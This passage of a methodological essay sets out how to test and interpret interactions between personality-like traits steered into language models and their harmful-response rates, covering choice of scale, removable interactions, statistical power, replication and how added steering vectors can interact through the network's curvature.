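Rohrer and Arslan work through a simulated case in which the disagreement is much larger. A company assigns some of its remote and on-site employees to a mentoring programme. Mentoring cuts the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The effect in percentage points is much larger on site (13.9 against 3.4), but the effect in log-odds is much larger for remote workers. They advise choosing the scale to suit the decision. A company that wants to lose as few people as possible this year should look at probabilities, and one that expects quitting on site to fall back to normal should look at log-odds.

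Fields differ on which scale to use. Psychologists tend to interpret the product term in a logistic regression directly, which means working in log-odds, while an *American Sociological Review* editorial quoted by Rohrer and Arslan declared the case "closed" against doing so. For harmful answers, probability is the right scale when we want to know how much harm results. The model above gives 190,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests. Whatever the cause, that is 40,000 more than adding the two effects would predict.

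Log-odds is the better scale for testing whether two traits act independently on one underlying tendency, or for applying a result to a model with a different baseline. If a safer model starts at 0.5% and each trait again multiplies the odds by 19/9, the two traits together raise the rate to 2.2%. Adding the original percentage-point increase instead would predict 14.5%. An interaction that appears in probability but disappears in log-odds is weak support for the claim about linear steering, because two independent effects are enough to produce it.

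*Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) shows that the common practice of fitting an ordinary linear regression to yes/no outcomes yields many false interactions when the outcome rate is far from 50%, as a well-aligned model's harmful-response rate is. In one of its examples, a study of genes, trauma and depression, the interaction was significant in the linear regression but not in the logistic one. "False" here means absent from the logistic model that generated the paper's simulated data. A linear regression on the rates above would correctly estimate the .04, but it would be a mistake to take that as evidence that the traits influence each other.

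### Interactions that a change of scale removes

The general argument comes from a paper on memory, *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978). In its hypothetical experiment, people recall words after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall drops further in one condition than in the other. The larger drop doesn't establish that forgetting is faster in that condition, because researchers want to know about the information left in memory but observe only the probability of recall, and nobody knows the exact curve that links the two. Loftus drew four plausible rising curves. Under two of them the interaction in recall was also an interaction in memory, under the third it disappeared, and under the fourth it reversed.

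The interaction in the worked regression is of this removable kind. Subtract 14 from every score in the table and the rows become 5, 10, 15, then 8, 16, 24, then 11, 22, 33. This is a multiplication table, so the logarithms of these numbers add perfectly and the interaction is gone. The trick is general. Any regression with a product term can be rewritten as

$$\hat y - \left(b_0-\frac{b_1b_2}{b_3}\right) = b_3\left(x_1+\frac{b_2}{b_3}\right)\left(x_2+\frac{b_1}{b_3}\right),$$

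and a logarithm turns the right-hand side into a sum, after a change of sign if necessary. It fails only when one of the brackets changes sign within the range of the data, and that happens exactly when the effect of one trait changes direction.

Psychologists call this kind of interaction a crossover. For instance, carefulness might cut harmful answers from 10% to 4% in a kind model but raise them from 20% to 30% in a callous one, because it makes the callous model do harm more thoroughly. No rescaling that preserves the order of the outcomes can remove this interaction. Whether the lines on a graph cross can depend on which trait is on the horizontal axis. In this example, the callous model's line stays above the kind model's when carefulness is on that axis, and the lines cross only when callousness is. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable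 interactions*, plot each type of interaction both ways, and one of their crossovers is also visible in only one of its two graphs.

In a two-by-two design, the effect of a trait is its main effect plus or minus half the interaction contrast. A crossover therefore needs a contrast more than twice as large as the smaller main effect, in absolute value. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest of the three effects in such a design, whether a main effect or the interaction, is always uninterpretable. The human evidence looks poor by this standard. If agreeableness has a standardised weight of −.26 and the product term has a weight of .1, the effect of agreeableness changes sign only when the other trait is 2.6 standard deviations from its mean, and interactions that small are nearly always removable.

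Removable interactions are common in published research, too. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined the 66 significant two-by-two interactions published in *Psychology and Aging* in 2008 and found only four clear crossovers. Another 42 were borderline, with lines that touched because one factor seemed to have no effect at one level of the other. These deserve caution as well, because a non-significant difference is poor evidence of no effect, particularly when performance is near its floor or ceiling. When the team asked 100 students and academics to interpret a removable interaction, four recognised that it was removable.

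With three or more levels of each trait, the data can sometimes rule out every additive scale without any crossover. One of Loftus's examples has these response probabilities:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | .50 | .70 | .90 |
| q | .45 | .50 | .65 |
| p | .10 | .35 | .55 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column rises from bottom to top, so there is no crossover interaction. Suppose that on some scale each cell were a row value plus a column value. Since .70 exceeds .65, $r+b>q+c$, and since .45 exceeds .35, $q+a>p+b$. Adding these and cancelling gives $r+a>p+c$, but the table has .50 for $r+a$ and .55 for $p+c$, so no such scale exists. Measurement theorists call this a failure of double cancellation. An experimenter who steers each trait at three strengths can check for it without collecting more data, though the differences need to be larger than the noise.

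Loftus thought response probability was interesting only as a sign of something in the mind. The harmful-response rate differs because people care about harmful answers for their own sake. A removable interaction in harm rates can therefore matter a great deal to whoever deploys the model, but it is limited evidence about how the traits work inside the model.

### Curves that look like interactions

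A nonlinear effect of a single trait can also produce a significant product term. In a Data Colada blog post, Simonsohn simulates an outcome $y=x_1^2$ plus noise. A second variable, $x_2$, has no effect on $y$ but correlates at .5 with $x_1$. Regressing $y$ on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ still gives a strong interaction.

This happens because $x_2$ resembles $x_1$, so $x_1x_2$ resembles $x_1\times x_1$. The regression omits the square, and the product picks up the curve in its place. If both traits follow a standard bivariate normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the coefficient of the product comes out at

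$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2},$$

which is .8 for a correlation of .5 and still .38 for a correlation of .2. It is zero only when the traits are uncorrelated. Collecting more data makes matters worse, since the estimate settles on the wrong value with ever more confidence. Simonsohn (2024), in *Interacting With Curves*, reports that the false-positive rate can reach 100% in realistic situations.

The simplest remedy is to add the squares:

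$$y=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_3x_1x_2+b_4x_1^2+b_5x_2^2.$$

Harris did this in the study of mental ability and misconduct. But squared terms only capture simple bends. Simonsohn recommends generalised additive models (GAMs), which estimate the shape of each trait's effect from the data. The analyst fits a smooth curve for each trait and a smooth surface for their joint effect, then plots predicted harm against one trait at low, middle and high levels of the other, which gives curves in place of the straight simple slopes.

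Both remedies have drawbacks. *Problems with products* shows in simulations that squared terms can absorb an omitted interaction, just as a product can absorb a curve. If two traits correlate strongly, it may not be possible to distinguish an interaction from a curve using the data. *Quantities of Interest for Interactions* (Serrano-Serrat, 2026) adds that the confidence intervals of GAMs tend to be too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in choosing how smooth the curve should be. It recommends refitting the whole model on resampled data.

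Some political scientists dispute that the product term in Simonsohn's example is wrong. He had criticised other tools they proposed for studying interactions, and they replied that he had not defined what the analysis should estimate. In *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)*, Hainmueller, Liu and colleagues (2025) examine how the average effect of $x_1$ differs between people with high and low $x_2$. When $y=x_1^2$ and the two correlate, people high on $x_2$ tend to be high on $x_1$, where the curve is steep, so one more unit of $x_1$ does affect them more on average.

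Serrano-Serrat uses an example about heat to distinguish two comparisons. If extreme temperatures damage health at an accelerating rate and poor people endure more of them, a further hot day will hurt the poor more on average. But rich and poor people with the same exposure may suffer equally. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the claim that trait combinations cause harm needs the second, which holds $x_1$ fixed and tests whether $x_2$ changes its effect. Simonsohn's warning therefore applies fully to that claim.

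Judge models usually return trait scores from 0 to 100, and analysts should keep these scores continuous rather than split them into "high" and "low" groups. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* shows that when two predictors correlate, splitting them can create an interaction even though the original effects were purely additive.

### Ceilings and floors

A bounded scale can make additive effects look like an interaction. Suppose two vectors each add 12 points to a model's true level of some behaviour, which starts at 80. The true level is 92 with either vector and 104 with both, so there is no interaction. A judge whose scale stops at 100 records the 104 as 100, which gives an interaction contrast of −4. A floor has the opposite effect. True values of −5, 5, 5 and 15 are also additive, but on a scale that starts at 0 the −5 becomes 0, and the contrast is +5. Floors are a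 greater concern than ceilings in studies of harm, as they were for the misconduct questionnaires.

Domingue and colleagues find that even fairly low levels of such censoring produce spurious interactions in a linear regression. Rohrer and Arslan point out that strong main effects make the problem worse by pushing more scores to the limit. For scores that pile up at one end of the scale, they recommend a censored regression, which treats a recorded 100 as "100 or more". For rating scales with a few categories, they recommend an ordinal regression. The spurious interactions disappear under these models in their simulated data.

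Logistic regression keeps predicted harmful-response rates between 0 and 1, but when a cell contains no harmful answers, the interaction contrast has no finite value because the log-odds of zero is minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a harmful and half a harmless answer to each cell, but the size of the interaction can then depend heavily on the fix. Using more requests or harder ones is a better solution, as far as the budget allows.

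### When the subjects are language models

Researchers can't assign an employee to be careless, but they can set both traits in a model and use every combination equally often, as the team with the nine cells did. The assigned levels are then uncorrelated, so a curved effect of one trait cannot show up in the product term. Hainmueller and colleagues say that random assignment of both variables is also typically needed to establish causal moderation, meaning that one variable actually changes the effect of the other. Serrano-Serrat shows that the two rival meanings of interaction coincide when the two variables are independent.

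A straight-line product term can still mislead in such an experiment. In one of Serrano-Serrat's simulations, the predictors were independent, but one had a skewed distribution and a V-shaped effect in one of two groups. The true difference between the groups' average slopes was −0.5, but the linear regression's estimates were positive on average. Evenly spaced levels avoid the skew, and testing at least three of them can reveal a curve, which a two-by-two design cannot do.

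Random assignment also protects only the variables that the experimenter assigned. If the team replaces the steering coefficients with trait levels as a judge measured them, the correlation can return, since a vector built for one trait often shifts others. Keeping the coefficients in the regression has its own problem. Suppose harm depends only on carelessness, through its square, and the callousness vector also raises carelessness, half as strongly as the carelessness vector does. Carelessness is then $x_1+0.5x_2$, and harm is

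$$(x_1+0.5x_2)^2=x_1^2+x_1x_2+0.25x_2^2.$$

Adding squared terms to the regression will not remove the product term. The two *vectors* interact, even though callousness as a trait has no effect on harm. Anyone who uses both vectors should know this. To distinguish it from an interaction between traits, the experimenter has to measure both traits in every cell.

Traits can also be correlated with other properties. Rohrer and Arslan simulate a randomised stress-reduction programme that seems to help neurotic people more, with a product coefficient of .38. Controlling for gender lowers the coefficient only to .33. Adding the product of treatment and gender lowers it to −.02, because the programme worked better for women and women in these data were more neurotic. Similarly, a prompt for carelessness may make answers shorter, and answer length, rather than carelessness, might alter the effect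 of callousness. Adding length to the regression only as a main effect would not reveal this.

### Checklist for a reported trait interaction

- The outcome and its scale, with the reason for choosing them and whether the choice came before the results.
- The harm rate or average score in every cell, including the one with neither trait, with its uncertainty and the number of answers behind it.
- The interaction contrast in both probability and log-odds when the outcome is a rate.
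- The coding of the traits, both main effects, the product coefficient, and the gain in $R^2$ or $f^2$ for a linear regression.
- A plot of simple slopes over the raw averages, and a plain statement of whether the effect of either trait changes direction.
- The result after adding squared terms or flexible curves, which requires at least three levels of each trait.
- The share of scores at the floor and at the ceiling.
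- Whether the experimenter assigned the traits or only measured them, how strongly they correlate, and how far each intervention moved the other trait.
- The number of trait pairs, outcomes and scales that the researchers tried, and a sample large enough for the effect they claim.

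## Planning the sample and checking whether interactions replicate

A sample that is more than large enough to show that carelessness makes a model more harmful can be far too small to show that carelessness and callousness interact. Psychologists have often tested interactions with samples that were too small, and most published interactions that other teams retested did not replicate.

### Why interactions need more data

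Suppose an experimenter collects $N$ scores, spread evenly over the four cells of a two-by-two design, and the scores within each cell have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The main effect of a trait compares one half of the data with the other. Each half contains $N/2$ scores, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

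The interaction contrast adds and subtracts four cell means, each based on only $N/4$ scores:

$$\sqrt{4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice the main effect's in the same data. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) also assumes that a typical interaction is half as large as the main effect. The ratio of the interaction to its standard error is then a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so raising that ratio to match the main effect's takes $4^2=16$ times as much data.

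The 16 depends entirely on that assumption. In general, the factor is

$$\left(\frac{2\times\text{main effect}}{\text{interaction contrast}}\right)^2.$$

In the first table of invented harm rates, the main effect of carelessness and the interaction contrast were both 12 percentage points, so the interaction would need four times the sample that the main effect needs. If a trait has an effect at only one level of the other trait, the interaction needs the same sample as that trait's main effect. If the trait's effect reverses between levels (a crossover), the contrast is larger still, so the interaction needs less data than that trait's main effect.

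Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. If a study is just large enough to have 80% power for a main effect, an interaction half as large, with twice the standard error, is 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the power to detect it is 10%. Gelman's simulation shows that the interactions that reach significance in such a study average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value. About one in 28 of these would have the wrong sign. A significant estimate from a small study is therefore a poor guide to the interaction's true size.

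The same problem affects researchers who add a moderator to a design that has already worked. According to Data Colada, if a two-cell study had 80% power, a four-cell study with as many subjects per cell has 51% power to show that the moderator removes the effect. If the moderator only reduces the effect by 70% and the original study had 100 subjects, the new one needs 800.

A survey like those on workplace misconduct needs about 630 people for 80% power to detect an interaction that raises the explained variance from 19% to 20%. Fewer than 100 would be enough to detect a main effect as strong as that of conscientiousness.

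### Measurement error counts twice

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences and not error. The figure of .64 that Vize and colleagues gave for the product of two traits holds when the traits are unrelated and each has a reliability of .8. If both are centred at zero with a variance of 1, the real part of $x_1x_2$ has a variance of $.8\times.8=.64$ and the observed product has a variance of 1, because the variances of independent centred variables multiply. If the traits are normally distributed with a correlation of $r$, and reliabilities of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the formula becomes

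$$\frac{\rho_1\rho_2+r^2}{1+r^2},$$

which is .67 for a correlation of .3. A moderate correlation between traits barely helps.

Measurement error reduces the variance that a predictor explains roughly in proportion to the predictor's reliability. With reliabilities of .8, a main effect needs $1/.8=1.25$ times the sample it would need with perfect measurement, and an interaction needs $1/.64=1.56$ times. Gelman's factor of 16 then becomes 20, or about 27 with reliabilities of .6.

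A commenter on Gelman's post argued that measurement error makes 16 too optimistic even in experiments, because subjects follow their assigned treatment to different degrees. A steering coefficient has no measurement error, so a test of whether two *vectors* interact loses no power this way, but a test of whether two *traits* interact does if it relies on trait scores from a judge model. Averaging the scores of many answers in each condition would make them more reliable.

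### How many responses a study of harm rates needs

Suppose a model answers harmfully 5% of the time with neither trait, 10% with either one and 25% with both. The interaction contrast is .10, the same as the main effect of each trait. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of responses per cell is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the contrast and $V$ is the sum of the variances that a single response contributes in the four cells. On the probability scale, a cell with harm rate $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$. On the log-odds scale, it contributes $1/[p(1-p)]$.

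| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast $\Delta$ | .10 | .351 |
| Variance $V$ | .415 | 48.6 |
| Responses per cell | about 325 | about 3,100 |

The two tests need such different sample sizes partly because the first compares 25% with a prediction of 15%, while the second compares it with the 19% from the earlier log-odds example, which is harder to distinguish from 25%. The log-odds of a rare event are also hard to estimate, and the cell with a 5% rate alone contributes 43% of the variance. A team with good reason to work in log-odds would therefore need to plan for about 12,400 responses in total, not 1,300.

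Safer models require larger samples. If all four rates were a tenth as high, the study would need about 3,900 responses per cell on the probability scale and 64,000 on the log-odds scale. Using requests that the model answers harmfully more often would give the same power with far fewer responses.

All of these figures assume that responses are independent, which is rarely true of language models.

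### How well published interactions replicate

The best direct evidence on whether interactions replicate comes from *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), in which 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, mostly with larger samples than the originals. They counted a replication as successful if its result was significant in the same direction as the original. Among the originally significant results, 23 of 49 main or simple effects replicated (47%), compared with 8 of 37 interactions (22%).

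Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, report a similar gap across four projects, with 8 of 41 interactions replicating against 48 of 90 other effects. This adds little independent evidence, since 37 of the 41 interactions come from the Open Science Collaboration. They also found that social psychologists tested interactions more often than cognitive psychologists did (44% of studies against 27%). Social psychology replicated worse in general, at 25% against 50% in the 2015 project. By a rough calculation, this difference between the fields would explain only about 5 points of the 25-point gap in replication rates between interactions and other effects.

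Altmejd and colleagues suggest that measurement error in either variable makes interactions harder to detect, and that researchers who fail to find a main effect often look for an effect in part of the sample. They concede that the replications of interactions may have had less statistical power. For comparison, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims of all kinds from papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from .25 to .10.

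Nobody has repeated interaction studies in personnel psychology on that scale, so the evidence there comes from statistical estimates. *All is well that replicates well* (Crede and Sotola, 2024) examined 244 tests of interactions from four leading journals in the organisational sciences and estimated their replicability at 37%. None of the studies reported a power analysis done in advance, and only one reported preregistering its hypotheses.

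The 37% comes from a method called z-curve, which works as follows:

1. Convert each p-value into a z-value, the size of the estimate in standard errors.
2. Discard the non-significant results (below 1.96), because researchers and journals publish those selectively.
3. Model the tests as a mixture of seven groups, whose true effects are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6 standard errors in size. Within each group, the z-values follow a bell curve centred on the true value.
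4. Find the mixture that best reproduces the significant z-values. If most of them are just above 1.96, power must have been low, since well-powered studies would often produce values of 3, 4 or 5.
5. Calculate the average power of the significant tests. This is the expected replication rate, the share that would be significant again if somebody repeated them exactly with the same sample sizes.

Real interactions replicate only 37% of the time if each study has 37% power, so a 37% replication rate does not mean that 63% of the interactions are false.

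Z-curve can also estimate an expected discovery rate, the share of *all* tests that would be significant, including unpublished ones. In *Magical Moderated-Multiple Regression*, Schimmack applied it to 449 results from a review of moderated regression in six management and applied psychology journals. The articles reported 52% of the results as significant, but he estimated an expected discovery rate of only 12%. He put the expected replication rate at 40%, close to Crede and Sotola's figure. Schimmack, who helped develop z-curve, thinks the lower estimate predicts actual replications better because nobody can repeat a psychological study exactly. The 22% in the Open Science Collaboration's project lies between the two estimates.

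Estimates of the discovery rate are less trustworthy than estimates of the replication rate, because they require inferring the unpublished results from the published ones. In *concerns about the z curve method* (2026), Erik van Zwet reports a simulation in which the 95% confidence intervals for the discovery rate contained the true value only 65% of the time, while those for the replication rate always did. In a second simulation, from his *Once more about the z-curve method* (2026), the true discovery rate was 25% and the average estimate was 35%.

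Schimmack objects that these simulations are unrealistic or use too few results, and says that about 50 significant results are enough. Replication Index's *Concerns About Z-Curve* (2026) adds that van Zwet's models ignore selective publication, the problem that z-curve is meant to solve. The second simulation used only about 25 significant results per data set, and when a reader tripled the sample, the intervals came close to their stated coverage. The software now warns users who have fewer than 300 significant results, and Crede and Sotola would be among them. Their figure of 37% is probably about right, but less precise than it looks.

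The review that Schimmack reanalysed also contains evidence that does not depend on z-curve. It covered 1,218 tests in 343 studies published between 1995 and 2014, and 54% were significant despite low power. That share rose from 41% in the first five years to 69% in the last five, while sample sizes stayed the same. According to the review, better theory explains some of the rise, but p-values also clustered just below .05. When recalculated p-values fell between .05 and .10, they agreed with the original conclusions about significance only 54% of the time. These patterns are hard to explain without selective reporting. Interactions are easy to report selectively because a regression can be published without one, so readers won't notice that a nonsignificant product term was left out.

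Murphy and Russell (2017) concluded in *Mend It or End It* that the usual designs and measures in organisational research virtually guarantee tiny moderator effects. They recommend testing interactions only with better measures, stronger designs and a realistic view of the drawbacks and benefits. Even a very plausible interaction can be small. A meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues found that ability and motivation had mostly additive effects on job performance, although one might expect ability to improve performance only in motivated people. They defend the meta-analysis in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*.

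### When an interaction is worth testing

*In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) argues that this pessimism goes too far. The paper contends that interactions replicate poorly because researchers tested too many implausible ones with too little power, and that some interactions are plausible and not especially hard to detect.

Their argument uses the positive predictive value, the probability that a significant result is true. If $\pi$ is the probability that the interaction exists before anyone collects data, and $\alpha$ is the significance level, then

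$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{power}\times\pi}{\text{power}\times\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

Schweizer and Köppel omit the factor $(1-\pi)$, which is correct only if the prior is expressed as odds, although they describe it as a probability. The difference is small at low priors. They suggest a prior of .10 for an interaction with neither a plausible mechanism nor indirect evidence, .25 for one with either, and .50 for one with both. With the full formula, those priors give the following results:

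| Prior | 10% power, $\alpha=.05$ | 80% power, $\alpha=.05$ | 80% power, $\alpha=.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .18 | .64 | .90 |
| .25 | .40 | .84 | .96 |
| .50 | .67 | .94 | .99 |

A pair of personality traits picked without a theory probably belongs in the first row or below it. Vize and colleagues found that about 5% of such interactions replicated. With a prior of .05, a significant result is more likely to be false than true, even in a study with 80% power. A stricter significance level would make a false positive much less likely.

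Power also depends on the expected pattern of means. Suppose carelessness has a 10-point effect when callousness is low. If high callousness reverses that effect, the interaction contrast is 20 points. If it removes the effect, the contrast is 10 points, and detecting it takes four times the sample. Schweizer and Köppel quote estimates by Sommet and colleagues that a typical crossover interaction requires 256 participants, one that removes an effect requires 1,024, and one that weakens an effect requires 5,575. These estimates are for typical effect sizes, and a theory that predicts a large interaction would justify a smaller sample.

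In Schweizer and Köppel's scheme, the most favourable case is a crossover interaction that a good theory predicts. Most of the hypotheses about traits and misconduct instead predict that one trait weakens the effect of another. Such interactions are worth studying if the theory is strong and the sample is large. Without a strong theory, they fall into what the paper calls the "danger zone".

Schweizer and Köppel also recommend more reliable outcome measures and designs in which the same participants experience every condition. Both are far easier to achieve with language models than with employees.

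### Responses are not independent subjects

Generating 3,100 responses per cell takes little compute. Researchers usually send the same harmful requests in every condition, which tends to make comparisons between conditions more precise. They also sample several answers to each request, and because those answers tend to be similar, they give less precise estimates than the same number of answers to different requests.

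Sharing requests between conditions helps, because differences in how dangerous or tempting the requests are cancel out when the experimenter compares conditions. However, the interaction itself can differ between requests, and more answers to the same requests do nothing to reduce that uncertainty. With $m$ requests and $k$ answers to each in every cell, the standard error of the contrast is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{s^2}{mk}},$$

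where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true contrast across requests and $s^2$ is the average random variation within a request, summed over the four cells.

With the earlier harm rates of 5%, 10%, 10% and 25%, the average contrast is .10. If the interaction comes entirely from a tenth of the requests, where having both traits raises the harm rate by 100 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects, then $\tau$ is .30. A team that samples 20 answers to each of 50 requests has 1,000 responses per cell. If it treats them all as independent, it calculates a standard error of .020. The correct value is about .045, which gives a power of roughly 60%, and more answers to the same requests could not raise the power much above 65%. Using 1,000 requests with one answer each would require the same number of responses and reduce the standard error to about .02.

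The simplest correct analysis is to calculate the interaction contrast for each request and treat the requests as the sample. A mixed-effects regression that lets the interaction vary between requests does much the same, as does a bootstrap that resamples whole requests.

Random seeds call for the same caution. A seed determines which words the model samples, so running 1,000 seeds is more like asking one employee the same question 1,000 times than like asking 1,000 employees. To support a claim about a trait, experimenters also need several versions of the system prompt or steering vector that sets it. If they use one prompt for callousness, the results may depend on its wording. If they use one steering vector, the results may depend on the questions used to build it.

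The number of models is usually the tightest limit. If a team tests four models and finds contrasts of .02, .06, .10 and .14, each measured almost perfectly, the mean is .08, but with only four models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.002 to .162. All four contrasts would also have the same sign one time in eight if positive and negative contrasts were equally likely. Models are not a random sample either, since many share training data or descend from the same base model. It is more honest to report the result for each model than to claim that traits interact "in language models".

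Using the same judge to score both the traits and the harm is also a problem. *Interaction Effects May Indeed Be Artifacts of Common Method Variance* (2026) disputes the common belief that a shared measurement method can only shrink interactions, never create them. Using different judges for traits and harm is a simple precaution.

### Testing many pairs of traits

Ten traits form $10\times9/2=45$ pairs. If no pair interacts and the tests are independent, testing each pair at the 5% significance level produces 2.25 false positives on average and a 90% chance of at least one. Testing every pair for three categories of harm on two scales would raise the number of tests from 45 to 270.

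The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives .0011 for 45 pairs. In the worked example, this increases the required sample from about 325 to 700 responses per cell on the probability scale, a modest increase given that the correction removes most of the false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and suits a study that aims only to find promising pairs. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $.05k/45$, and accepts the first $k$ results. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5% if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

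Testing every pair of the ten traits takes 56 cells: one with no trait, ten with one trait and 45 with two. Every contrast uses the cell with no trait, so if its measured harm rate is two points too high by chance, all 45 contrasts rise by two points and it can look as if every pair interacts. The experimenter should therefore collect many more responses in that cell, and somewhat more in the single-trait cells.

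Another design switches each of the ten traits on or off at random for every response. Every pair then uses all the data, so 2,800 responses give 700 per cell for each pair, whereas 56 separate cells of 700 would take 39,200. But this design estimates each interaction as an average over the other eight traits, about four of which are on in a typical response. Steering with that many vectors at once could easily make the text incoherent.

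Whichever design the team chooses, it should confirm the results on data not used to select them. It can divide the requests into two sets at the start, search all 45 pairs in the first set, and test perhaps three of them in the second. The significance level for confirmation is then .05/3, or .017. The team must split the data by request, because new answers to the same requests would reproduce any peculiarity of those requests. It should also make the second sample large enough to detect the smallest interaction that would matter in practice, because estimates selected as the largest of 45 are usually too large.

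### Preregistering and replicating the test

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results. It is easier to undermine in studies of models than in studies of people, because a team can run the whole experiment privately in an afternoon and then register whatever worked. A convincing plan therefore describes any pilot runs and sets aside requests that the team has not yet sent to the model.

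The plan should name the pairs of traits, the expected sign of each interaction and the scale of the outcome. It should also fix the exact model versions, the steering strengths, the judge and its instructions, and the numbers of requests and answers. Two further decisions matter more than they might seem to:

- **When to stop.** Cheap responses make it tempting to keep generating until the result is significant. Testing after each fifth of the data, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.
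- **What to exclude.** Strong steering can produce nonsense, and adding two vectors pushes the activations further than adding one. A rule that drops incoherent answers will therefore remove most from the cell with both traits, which can create or hide an interaction.

The team must also decide what would count as evidence against an interaction, because a small study can fail to detect a large interaction. It could specify in advance that interaction contrasts within 5 percentage points of zero are too small to matter, and conclude that the effects are close to additive if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. If the true rates in the four cells are 5%, 10%, 10% and 15%, 80% power requires about 1,200 independent responses per cell.

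Rerunning the experiment with the same seeds only checks the code. A useful replication changes something that the claim says should not matter:

| What changes | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random seeds only | The first result was sampling noise |
| Harmful requests | The interaction belongs to a few requests |
| Wording of the trait prompts, or questions used to build the vectors | It belongs to one version of the intervention |
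| Judge model | It comes from how the first judge scores answers |
| Target model | It does not generalise beyond the first model |

The replication also needs a larger sample than the published contrast implies. Effects in the Open Science Collaboration's replications were on average half their original size, and detecting an interaction half as large as reported takes four times as many observations.

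## What adding steering vectors can and cannot represent

When an engineer adds two steering vectors inside a network, their combined effect on behaviour can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The engineer has little control over this interaction because it depends on the layers after the addition.

### Adding vectors and adding effects

Let $h$ be the residual stream at one layer and one token position. An engineer who adds an amount $a$ of one trait vector and $b$ of another gets

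$$h' = h + a v_1 + b v_2.$$

At that layer the interaction contrast is zero by construction:

$$(h+av_1+bv_2)-(h+av_1)-(h+bv_2)+h=0.$$

Behaviour depends on what the rest of the network does with $h'$. Let $f$ be the function that maps the activation at this layer to the outcome, such as the probability of a harmful answer. If $f$ were linear, each vector would change the outcome by the same amount whether or not the other was present, so the contrast would be zero for the outcome too.

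If $f$ is curved, a second-order expansion around $h$ gives

$$f(h') \approx f(h) + a\,g^\top v_1 + b\,g^\top v_2 + \tfrac12a^2\,v_1^\top Hv_1 + \tfrac12b^2\,v_2^\top Hv_2 + ab\,v_1^\top Hv_2.$$

Here $g$ contains the slopes of $f$ at $h$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the activation moves. In the interaction contrast, every term that contains only $a$ or only $b$ cancels, which leaves

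$$ab\,v_1^\top Hv_2.$$

The factor $v_1^\top Hv_2$ is the rate at which moving along $v_2$ changes the slope along $v_1$. It can be positive or negative, so additive steering can produce interactions of either sign. But the engineer can adjust only $a$ and $b$, and once these are chosen to get the desired effect of each trait, the network's curvature determines the interaction. Since $H$ depends on $h$, the same two vectors can interact differently on different prompts.

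Halving both coefficients halves the linear effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter, so weak steering looks more additive than strong steering in the same model. A near-zero contrast at low strength is therefore poor evidence that the interaction is small at higher strengths. The expansion is only a rough approximation for large steps, but if $f$ is smooth, the contrast is still exactly $ab$ times the average of $v_1^\top Hv_2$ over the parallelogram with the four states at its corners.

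In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of curvature in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their outcome was the log-probability of a first token that signals the behaviour, such as the "I" that begins many refusals. They estimated its second derivatives for four behaviours at three layers of each model, averaging over 12 prompts. In all 36 cases, the largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest.

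Part of the curvature comes from the softmax, the function that turns the model's scores for possible tokens into probabilities, and part comes from nonlinearity in the layers themselves. Azizi and colleagues report that the softmax part is usually larger. Its size in each direction depends on how sensitive the later layers are to that direction, which varies from prompt to prompt. The team steered with one vector at a time, so these results don't show how any two traits interact, but they make it unlikely that $H$ is negligible.

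### Orthogonal vectors can still interact

Trait vectors can interact even if they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so that $v_1^\top v_2=0$. The interaction depends on $v_1^\top Hv_2$, and orthogonality guarantees that this is zero only if $f$ curves equally in every direction.

Suppose $f$ has a curvature of 100 along one sharp direction and 1 along all others. Two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.1 along the sharp direction, and their other components cancel this overlap, so the vectors are orthogonal. The sharp direction contributes $100\times0.1\times0.1=1$ to $v_1^\top Hv_2$ and the other directions contribute −0.01, so the total is 0.99. A vector's curvature along itself, $v_1^\top Hv_1$, is 1.99. The two orthogonal vectors therefore interact about half as strongly as two copies of the same vector would, although only 1% of each vector's squared length lies along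 the sharp direction. In the measurements by Azizi and colleagues, 1–5% of a typical steering vector lay along the sharpest directions.

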